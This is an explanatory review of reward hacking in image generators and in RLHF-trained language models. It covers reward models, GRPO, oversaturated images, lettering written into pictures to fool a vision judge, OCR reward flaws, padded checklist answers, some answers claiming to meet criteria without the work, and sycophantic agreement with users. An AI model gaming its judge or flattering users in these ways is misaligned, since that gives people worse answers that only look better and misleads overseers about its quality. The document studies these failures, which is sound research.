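# Semantic reward hacking in image generators and in language models trained with human feedback: how far the two are alike

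## How are image generators and language models trained to please a judge?

Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture, and large language models turn a prompt into more text. Developers build both in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large collection of text or captioned pictures to produce similar material. Output that resembles the training data is not necessarily what a user wants, so developers then tune the network to score well with a judge, which is whatever scores the outputs. The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the judge is a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers of image generators have since adopted most of this method.

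Because the judge only approximates human approval, tuned image generators drift towards oversaturated colour, unrequested lettering and pictures that all look alike, and tuned chatbots drift towards padding, flattery and agreement with whatever the user has said. Researchers call it reward hacking when the judge's score (the proxy reward) rises while progress on the true goal stalls or reverses. How similar these failures are in images and text depends partly on how similar the training is, and the two kinds of training overlap a lot.

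### From votes to a score

Pairwise comparison is one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. A reward model turns a large pile of such choices into a number for any single output. The link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), then

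P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. Training then adjusts the network to make people's choices more probable under the formula. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) explains that this widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. In the example, the gap grows a little if the annotator picked A, but if the annotator picked B, the correction is nearly three times as strong and in the opposite direction.

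The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, therefore shifts the scores so that answers written by human labellers average 0. The formula also has no score at which an output is good enough, so a higher score always counts as better.

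Image judges are now built the same way. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of anonymous models. The reward model has 27 billion parameters and takes both text and images as input, with one added layer that outputs the score.

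### A charge for straying

With a judge in hand, the obvious plan is to tune the generator for the highest possible score. Almost nobody does only that. The usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model, the generator as it stood before this training:

average judge's score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take the outputs of the trained model, ask how many times more probable each one is than under the reference model, and average the logarithms. The number β sets the price. At β = 0.04, an output that training has made a thousand times more probable adds a charge of about 0.28 points. The logarithm makes the charge grow slowly, so a large enough gain in score can pay for a long journey. (The objective has an exact solution,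 in which the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by an exponential of the score.)

A reward model is only as good as the examples it has seen. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, one of the two purposes of the KL penalty is therefore to keep outputs close to those the reward model learned from. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as a stand-in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.4 on the larger reward model. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.2. A well-chosen KL penalty prevented this collapse, but raised the score only modestly, to 16.8.

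### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning was made for agents that take one action after another. A language model fits that description easily because it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the reward model scores the answer once, when it is complete.

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, does not work from left to right. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the same framework covers this too. The correspondence runs as follows:

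- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where the judge scores the finished picture.

Splitting the process into steps provides probabilities that can be calculated, which the training method needs to make good outputs more likely. The probability of a finished picture is intractable, but the probability of a single denoising step has a simple formula, because each step draws from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. Black and colleagues compared their step-by-step method with one that treats the whole picture as a single action, and the step-by-step method scored higher on all three rewards they tried.

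The match with text is close, except that each denoising step revises the whole picture, while a language model never changes a token it has written.

### Four ways to apply pressure

Policy-gradient training is the method both fields share. The generator produces outputs, the judge scores them, and the update raises the probability of the actions that led to high scores and lowers the rest. A popular variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), came from language models and reached image generators in 2025 through methods such as Flow-GRPO. It draws several outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other. If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.4, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.14. The best picture gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get 0. Because of the division, a group whose scores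 barely differ can produce equally strong updates.

Image developers have a more direct option. A picture is a grid of continuous numbers and many judges are neural networks, so developers can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and send that gradient back into the generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that do this, ReFL and DRaFT. It also relays a hypothesis from earlier work that such methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the judge's own gradients. Gradients can't pass as smoothly through text, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another.

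Guidance uses a gradient from the judge to move the image towards a higher score at each denoising step, without changing the generator's weights. Black and colleagues tried it on the prompt "wolf" with a judge that scores beauty. Guidance raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14, while reinforcement learning reached 6.63. It took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling. Reward hacking can still happen when the generator's weights are frozen. *MIRA* (2025) examines a related technique, which searches for the starting noise that leads to the best final score, and finds that maximising the score alone in this way often produces high-contrast, oversaturated or unnatural images.

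Best-of-n is the simplest of the four methods and works the same way for images and text. It draws n outputs from an unchanged model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The original model could have produced that output without the selection step, so the pressure toward high scores is mild when n is small and grows with n.

### The judges in use

For images, the oldest judge still in wide use is CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. The aesthetic predictor used as the judge in the wolf experiment is a linear model that takes CLIP's features as input and was trained on 176,000 human ratings. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences, and ImageReward is a similarly trained version of BLIP, a network like CLIP. HPSv3 is a newer judge in the HPS line.

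Vision-language models, which take in a picture and answer in words, allow more elaborate judging. Black and colleagues had one describe each picture, then scored how closely the description matched the prompt. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions. The reward was the share of questions to which a vision-language model answered yes. Narrower judges include object detectors, which test whether the requested items are present and in the right places, and OCR rewards, which measure how well text-reading software recovers the requested words from the image.

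Language models are trained with a similar range of judges. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey three families: reward models built from human choices, language models that grade in place of people, and programs that check a result, such as unit tests for code. Developers also grade text with checklists much like those used for images.

None of these judges captures everything that people care about. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides the image judges into learned ones, which are accurate only near their training data, and rule-based ones such as OCR, which measure only one attribute. More data helps but does not remove the problem. When Ban and colleagues tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev against their own reward model alone, with its five million votes, the score kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and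 then declined. With a second generator, Ideogram 4, they added an OCR reward to the same judge. The best version beat the untuned model in only 27% of comparisons, although another AI model, not a person, judged them.

### What counts as reward hacking

He and colleagues give a formal definition. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy reward, and J(π, R) for the average true reward that a model π earns. The proxy is hackable, relative to the reference model, if

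J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

Under this definition, a judge is hackable if some model that scores as well as possible with it is worse, by the true standard, than the model before tuning. The definition comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who also require the judge's scores to correlate with the true reward on outputs from the model before tuning. He and colleagues leave this condition out. Without it, a judge that reversed the true reward would count as hackable, though no developer would have chosen it as a proxy. The definition is stricter than common usage, which includes cases where the score rises but true quality stays the same.

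Nobody can observe the true reward, so experiments need a substitute, often a judge that was not used in training. He et al. tuned an image generator on OCR score alone, with prompts such as a storefront bearing a given word. The OCR score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the score from HPSv3, the held-out judge, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. If HPSv3 is a fair substitute for the true reward, the tuned model meets the definition of reward hacking.

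This definition covers very different failures, and Black and colleagues report two of them. In one experiment, the reward was the size of the compressed image file, and the generator learned to produce high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. Noise really is hard to compress, so the reward was measured correctly but was a poor goal. In another experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals and a vision-language model judged the results. The generator began to write the number into the scene, and one picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. This is a typographic attack, in which text in an image causes a vision model to report what is written instead of what is pictured.

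The turtles are a case of semantic reward hacking, a working name, not an established term, for reward hacking through content or style in outputs that remain realistic images or fluent text. Language models show the same split. Laidlaw and colleagues note that strong optimisation eventually yields nonsensical responses, which any reader would spot. Padding and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice) are harder to catch, because each such answer reads perfectly well on its own. Four semantic exploits in pictures have a plausible counterpart in text:

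| What the judge's score favours | In pictures | In text |
|---|---|---|
| More of a measurable quality | Oversaturated colour and high contrast | Longer, padded answers |
| Apparent success at the task | The requested answer written into the scene | Agreement with the user |
| An attractive surface | Glossy, dramatic finish | Polished, flattering prose |
| One reliable formula | Near-identical pictures from different random draws | Near-identical answers from different random draws |

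## Why do pictures grow more saturated and answers grow longer?

Saturation and length are the easiest of these tendencies to compare, because a program can measure each as a single number. For a picture, the program converts every pixel from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, then averages the saturation, which runs from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour. For an answer, it counts the characters. Neither number measures quality, since a picture of a flower market should be more colourful than one of a foggy street, and some questions need a long answer. A rise in either number is a problem when training causes it on the same prompts without improving the outputs.

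### What a preference judge does to colour

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both reads and generates images, in four runs of about 3,000 steps each. The first run used HPS, a judge trained on human preferences, and the second used an object detector. The third used an alignment judge, a fine-tuned vision-language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. The fourth combined HPS and the detector. They tracked each run with eight scores.

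| Judge used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, match with the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colour |
| Object detector | Object detection | Human preference, aesthetic score, image quality | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| Alignment judge | Match with the prompt | Human preference, aesthetic score, image quality | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
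| HPS and detector | Both, more moderately | Smaller trade-offs than with one judge | Still oversaturated |

The HPS curves stop at step 1,200 because the scores collapsed soon afterwards. Every run also produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. HPS offers almost no protection against these errors. On 202 pairs of pictures, one with such errors and one without, it gave the clean picture the higher score 108 times, barely better than chance. Training a generator on HPS therefore encourages brighter colours but does almost nothing to correct the limbs.

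Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how good the generator was before training. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o grades pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. HPS training improved the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on all three and raised its overall grade from 0.28 to 0.36. The seven-billion-parameter version gained in beauty (0.55 to 0.65) but lost realism (0.55 to 0.47) and a little consistency, and its overall grade fell from 0.47 to 0.45. If GPT-4o's grades are a fair substitute for the true reward, only the larger model ended up worse than it began. A plausible reason is that the smaller model's pictures were so poor that HPS training could still correct real faults.

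Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a sharper collapse in FLUX.1-dev, another open image generator. When they trained it with GRPO against HPSv2, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. When they used UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, the score also kept rising, but the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The direction of the drift therefore depends on the judge, and reinforcement learning does not always oversaturate pictures.

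Other preference models may not detect the problem. After HPSv2 training, FLUX.1-dev scored slightly higher on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, none of which was used in the training. Scores fell only on tests of whether the pictures followed the prompt. On the paper's own benchmark, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 and the score for following the requested style from 83.9 to 75.2. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are built on CLIP, as HPSv2 is, so they may well share its bias towards saturated colour.

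### How a gap of one thousandth becomes a full-strength update

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The normalised score, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces each output. Take two groups of four pictures:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | 0.3015 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
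| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The gaps in the first group are a hundred times smaller, yet the advantages are identical. If gaps of a thousandth were random noise, the updates would mostly cancel out over many prompts, but they add up if the judge always scores the more colourful picture a thousandth of a point higher. Each group then pushes the generator towards more colour as strongly as if the gaps were large. *Pref-GRPO* calls this effect "illusory advantage".

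The evidence for this account is mixed. HPSv2 gives more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward, and the run that used it collapsed sooner, as the account predicts, but this compares only two judges, which also differ in other ways. In a better test, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but replaced each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that it outscored, and the drift towards darkness became much weaker.

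This shows that the form of the reward matters, but not that the amplification of small gaps was the cause. The four pictures in the first group would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising these gives the same advantages as before (−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34). Win rates do make a difference when one picture scores far above the rest. In a group of eight, the size used in these experiments, a single outlier can earn an advantage close to +2.65 from raw scores, but only +1.53 from win rates if the others all have different scores. Perhaps switching to win rates worked by removing this extra advantage for extreme pictures.

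### From length bias to checklists

Researchers have documented the growing length of language models' answers for longer than the growing saturation of generated pictures. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated length correlations in RLHF, and later work cites it for the finding that reward models are prone to length bias. Answers have also grown much longer in training that uses checklists, or rubrics, with a language model as the grader. Rubrics had seemed a possible remedy because developers can see which criteria earned points, and how many.

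Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. They wanted to distinguish between two possible causes, a grader that awards points wrongly and a checklist that leaves something out. To find wrongly awarded points, they had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the same answers against the same criteria.

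Reward hacking was much worse with a weak grader. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned points early in training and 65% later. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Medical answers also grew more under the weak grader, to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

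Even the strong grader did not prevent the second problem. On the medical questions, judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the same three models preferred the untrained one for 78.4%. Answers had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7, moved as follows:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
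|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is that about 90% of the checklists' weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what an answer should mention, but impossible to list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more of the first kind, but length was unrelated to how many of the second kind they met. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations and do not prove that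 the checklists caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to proof because it changes one thing at a time. Checklist training on medical questions raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training. Its score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in verbose text.

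According to the paper, this happens because adding up scores lets easy points make up for hard ones. Suppose a checklist has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that does this and meets three other criteria scores 0.4. An answer that leaves it out but mentions seven minor matters scores 0.7, so training reinforces the second answer. The scoring favours easy points even before any training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

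Is length itself the problem, then? Halving the maximum length made the trained model's answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria hardly moved, from 26.0 to 27.1. Keeping the wording of every criterion and awarding points only for whole groups of them raised it to 34.9. Training on example answers from the same dataset, with no reinforcement learning, produced a score of 66.3, above the untrained model's, so the data was not at fault either. Grouping the criteria thus recovered about a third of the loss and shortening the answers almost none of it, so the adding up of separate points explains at least part of the damage and length alone very little. (One caution is that a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria.)

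Checklists have another weakness. A criterion that earns points at every training step is a fixed target, and a model can learn a template that satisfies it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found an extreme case in which answers increasingly claimed to meet the checklist even though the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups. In such a group, the checklist gives GRPO no training signal because every score equals the mean. Any difference in reward between the answers has to come from another part of the reward, such as a length penalty.

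### Right up to a point

It is reasonable for the judges to reward colour and completeness. HPS agrees well with human preferences on ordinary images. A richly coloured picture is often better than a washed-out one, and an answer that covers the symptoms, treatment and risks is often better than one that covers only the treatment.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a judge goes wrong. Suppose people's approval of a picture with saturation s is 10s − 20s², which peaks at a saturation of 0.25. The judge was trained only on pictures with saturations between 0.10 and 0.20. Over that range approval rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the judge fits a straight line, 0.4 + 4s. It correctly ranks every pair it was trained on. At a saturation of 0.5, however, people's approval falls to 0 while the judge's score rises to 2.4. More pairs from the same range would not reveal the mistake, but training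 the generator does, because it leads to pictures unlike those the judge learned from.

The results for text also depend on how much the task needs the extra material. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, checklist training lowered the score for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that the model may have worked the new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Adding material is also not an exploit when the user wants more of it, and on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage, the ordinary checklist sum did better than the paper's own replacement for it.

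The image judge appears to reward colour directly, so more colour means a higher score. A checklist can make answers longer even if it doesn't reward length, because each extra mention is another chance to earn a point and few criteria take points away for irrelevant material. Older reward models with a length bias are more similar to HPS.

### Saturation without a reward model

Image generators have another source of strong colour that involves no judge. Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance when they generate a picture. At every denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

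guided prediction = prediction with prompt + (w − 1) × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale w sets the strength of the guidance, and w = 1 means no guidance. A higher scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and usually look better, but it reduces variety and oversaturates the colours. The wolf experiment used a different technique, guidance with a judge's gradient.

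*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) explains the saturation by splitting the difference between the two predictions into two parts. One part points in the same direction as the prediction with the prompt, so adding it multiplies the whole picture by a number greater than 1. If this part is 2% as large as the prediction and w is 15, the multiplier is 1 + 14 × 0.02 = 1.28. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 then becomes 0.64, and 0.8 becomes 1.02, which is out of range. The other part is at right angles to the prediction and changes the content. In the paper's experiments, applying only the first part made the picture more saturated and hardly any better, while applying only the second improved it without oversaturation.

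Their modified guidance shrinks the first part and limits the size of each change. On Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, it reduced mean saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 at w = 15. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) instead attributes the oversaturation to redundant information that builds up in the broad, slowly varying parts of the picture during denoising. The exact mechanism is therefore open to dispute, but both papers trace the oversaturation to the sampling procedure, and neither explanation requires a reward model.

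A vivid picture from a commercial generator does not prove reward hacking. Controlled training runs are better evidence. Wang and colleagues generated all their test pictures with the same prompts, the same starting noise and a guidance scale of 3.5. The model trained on HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures, the one trained on UnifiedReward produced dark ones, and the one trained on pairwise comparisons kept the original style. Guidance alone cannot explain these differences, because the scale was the same for all three models.

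The two causes could still work together. Training might increase the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, so that a scale of 3.5 has a stronger effect than before. An experimenter could test this by measuring mean saturation before and after training at several guidance scales, including w = 1, using the same prompts and starting noise. If the judge is the cause, saturation should rise after training even at w = 1. If guidance is the cause, saturation should rise with w by the same amount in both models. A rise after training that appears only at higher w would mean that training had made the generator more sensitive to guidance.

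Two experiments on text would also work for pictures. In the first, an experimenter could raise the saturation of a fixed set of pictures in small steps and record both the judge's score and people's preferences at each step. If the score keeps rising after people's approval has peaked, the judge has a flaw that training can exploit, whatever guidance does. The second, which corresponds to shortening the answers, would return the saturation of the trained generator's pictures to its level before training and have people compare them with pictures from the untrained generator. Reducing saturation would not restore the accuracy of the objects drawn, which also fell in Hong and colleagues' HPS run.

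## Is writing the answer into a picture like agreeing with the user?

Extra colour or extra length raises a score a little at a time, but a model can also supply the conclusion the judge is supposed to reach. An image generator might write "six" above a crowd of turtles, and a language model might assure a user that a bad plan is sound. Text in a picture is a plausible counterpart to sycophancy only when nobody asked for it and the generator adds it because it sways the judge. When the user did ask for words, on a shop sign for instance, the problem is instead that the OCR reward ignores the rest of the picture.

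### Lettering that nobody asked for

For the turtles, Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA answer a question such as "what is happening in this image?", then used BERTScore to compare the answer with the prompt. BERTScore matches each word in the prompt with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities. This average measures recall, so extra material in the answer doesn't lower the score.

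Suppose the prompt is "six turtles". The description "a group of turtles on grass" matches "turtles" but has nothing close to "six", while "turtles under a sign with the words six turtles" matches both. Lettering can therefore raise the score either by leading LLaVA to report six animals or by being quoted in its description. Black and colleagues describe the exploit as a misreading of the number, but the reward would rise in both cases. The spelling doesn't have to be right, as "sixx ttutttas" shows.

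The same judge worked much better on prompts that described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures came to match these prompts far more closely, even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the untuned generator had never managed. They also turned into cartoons, though the prompts hadn't asked for this. Black and colleagues suspect that animals doing human activities are usually cartoons in the pretraining data, but they also suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Perhaps lettering appeared in the counting task because this generator found it harder to draw exactly six animals than to draw something resembling the word "six". The paper shows examples of the exploit but doesn't report how often it occurred, so it establishes that training can produce a typographic attack, but not that it usually does.

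CLIP has the same weakness, and its scoring formula shows why a few letters can change the result so much. CLIP turns the picture and each candidate caption into vectors, and measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them. To choose between captions, it divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with exponentials. With a temperature of 0.01 and invented similarities of 0.28 for "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 for "a photo of a mouse", the dog caption gets a probability of 95%. If adding a tag with the word "mouse" to the picture raises the second similarity to 0.30 and leaves the first at 0.28, the dog caption's probability drops to 12%.

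Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, show a real example in which a yellow tag with the word "mouse" makes CLIP classify a dog as a mouse. When they added wrong class names to pictures from ten standard datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. Object detectors built on CLIP were also vulnerable. People chose the misleading words in these tests, but a generator trained to score well with CLIP could find by trial and error which words raise its score. Those words would name what the prompt asked for, on a picture that doesn't show it.

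Something similar seems to have happened before anyone trained diffusion models with reinforcement learning. In 2021, hobbyists began steering image generators with CLIP's score, and many noticed words from the prompt appearing as lettering in the picture. These reports are anecdotal. PickScore and HPSv2 may have inherited the weakness from CLIP, but the HPS runs produced saturated colours and no reported lettering. A judge can apparently have this flaw without training exploiting it, perhaps because another flaw is easier to exploit.

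### When the words are the task

Now suppose the prompt is "A storefront with 'GARDO' written on it". Here the lettering is what the user wants, and a program can check it. The usual OCR reward is

1 − min(d, ℓ) / ℓ

where ℓ is the length of the requested text and d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the text that the software reads into the requested text. One wrong letter in "GARDO" gives a reward of 0.8. In the version released with Flow-GRPO, d is 0 if the requested text appears anywhere within the text that the software reads. A shopfront with the right name and a wall of gibberish beside it can therefore get full marks, and so can a shopfront with no believable door or street.

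He and colleagues found that training on this reward alone lowered several other scores besides the held-out HPSv3 score. The aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67 and a measure of variety from 21.84 to 18.15. The score on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.63 to 0.52, so the generator had become worse at following other kinds of instruction as it got better at writing. These losses were avoidable. A run with a small KL penalty, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, still reached an OCR score of 0.86, with GenEval at 0.64 and the aesthetic score at 5.08.

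People noticed the damage too. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, had 12 expert raters compare pairs of pictures on aesthetics, match with the prompt and image quality, using 100 prompts for each kind of reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward raised its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but the raters judged its pictures worse than the untuned model's on both aesthetics and quality. A second model, trained with reference pictures as well as the OCR reward, reached the same accuracy of 0.91 and won 85.3% of the aesthetic comparisons against the Flow-GRPO model. Two models can thus be equal on the OCR reward and far apart in the eyes of people. (The raters went through calibration and resolved inconsistent answers, so their 12,000 judgments are not fully independent.)

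The OCR reward can also misjudge the letters themselves. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, trained a generator to draw single characters in the style of a film poster. The reward was the probability that OCR software assigned to the intended character. The generator produced several small copies of the character instead of one clear one. Choi and colleagues do not explain why, but they shrank the pictures to 25 by 25 pixels before testing them because OCR software could not interpret larger characters. If the software used in training had the same limitation, it would have recognised small copies more easily than one large character.

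To fix this, they multiplied the reward by e^−(n−1), where n is the number of characters detected. The reward for a single letter recognised with a probability of 0.60 stays at 0.60, while the reward for four copies recognised with a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.05.

Malformed letters are harder to catch. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors that OCR software and vision-language models make when they read generated text. They fill in the expected word, so a character with a missing stroke counts as correct, and they skip blurred or distorted text. Both errors reduce the edit distance and inflate the reward. For example, if a sign should read "COFFEE" and one F is missing a bar, software that fills in the expected word still outputs "COFFEE", and the picture scores 1 although a person could see the fault.

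Zhu and colleagues built a recogniser that marks malformed characters, using about 1.4 million labelled samples, many of them Chinese characters with strokes deleted, swapped or added. They report that using it as part of the reward improved Chinese text from Qwen-Image, a strong open generator, by 4% in structural quality and 8.7% in textual accuracy. The same recogniser produced these scores, so a held-out judge needs to confirm the result.

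This tolerance for bad lettering connects the two problems. A model that can read a sign with a broken F is useful in daily life, because most signs in photographs are real signs with real words. When such a model scores generated images, the generator can stop before the letters are right. In the counting task, LLaVA accepted "sixx ttutttas", so the generator could leave the number of animals wrong.

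### How much of the text improvement is real?

OCR training teaches image generators more than tricks. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested the released Flow-GRPO text model on 200 prompts outside its training data, with 32 pictures per prompt. The mean OCR reward rose from 0.54 before training to 0.92 after it. The share of pictures in which the software found the whole requested string, ignoring capitals and spaces, rose from 0.19 to 0.64.

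| Length of the requested text | Exact on one try, before | Exact on one try, after | Exact at least once in 32 tries, before | Exact at least once in 32 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 28% | 73% | 85% | 96% |
| 14 to 16 characters | 16% | 65% | 79% | 100% |
| 17 characters or more | 10% | 51% | 71% | 97% |
| All 200 prompts | 19% | 64% | 79% | 97% |

The gap between 0.92 and 0.64 matters to users because a sign with one wrong letter in ten earns a reward of 0.9, but a shop owner would not hang it up. The share of exact matches, which more than tripled, is therefore the more useful number.

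Selection alone could achieve part of this improvement. If OCR software picks the best of 12 pictures from the untuned model, the result is exact about as often as a single picture from the trained model. But selection could not easily match the trained model on the hardest strings. The untuned model failed all 32 attempts on 42 of the 200 strings. The trained model got 37 of these right at least once, including "Unlock Secrets", which went from 0 successes to 28. On average, it rendered the 42 strings correctly in 35% of its pictures. A model that fails 32 times might still have a success rate of up to about 9%, so the untuned model may have been able to render some of the 42 strings, but a rise to 35% is too large to be explained by bad luck. Neither model rendered "Mitochondria Powerhouse" or "E=mc²" correctly.

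This evidence is weakened by the use of the same judge for training and for scoring exact matches, with nobody checking the pictures by eye. If Zhu and colleagues are right about how OCR software treats malformed letters, some of the 64% counted as exact would look wrong to a person. Accepting the requested string within a longer one could add more false successes. These errors seem unlikely to account for the whole increase, because the untuned model was scored just as leniently and still reached only 19%. Human comparisons also give some indirect support. People preferred Mao and colleagues' own OCR-trained model to the untuned one on match with the prompt in 77.6% of comparisons, although its training also used reference pictures.

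The storefront, then, is more like the overlong medical answers than like sycophancy. In both cases the generator really does more of what the judge measures, and the damage is to qualities the judge doesn't measure. With the repeated letters and the broken strokes, the judge also measures incorrectly what it is supposed to measure. The turtle picture is the only case in which words replace what the user requested.

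### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic model may praise a poor essay because the user is proud of it, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or repeat a user's mistake as fact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found such behaviour in all of them. When users questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it tried to find the cause.

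Sharma and colleagues examined the human choices that developers use to train reward models. With other features of the answers held constant, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In a separate test, people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Human preferences can therefore encourage sycophancy, but they don't fully explain it. The model in the study was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and selecting answers with a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

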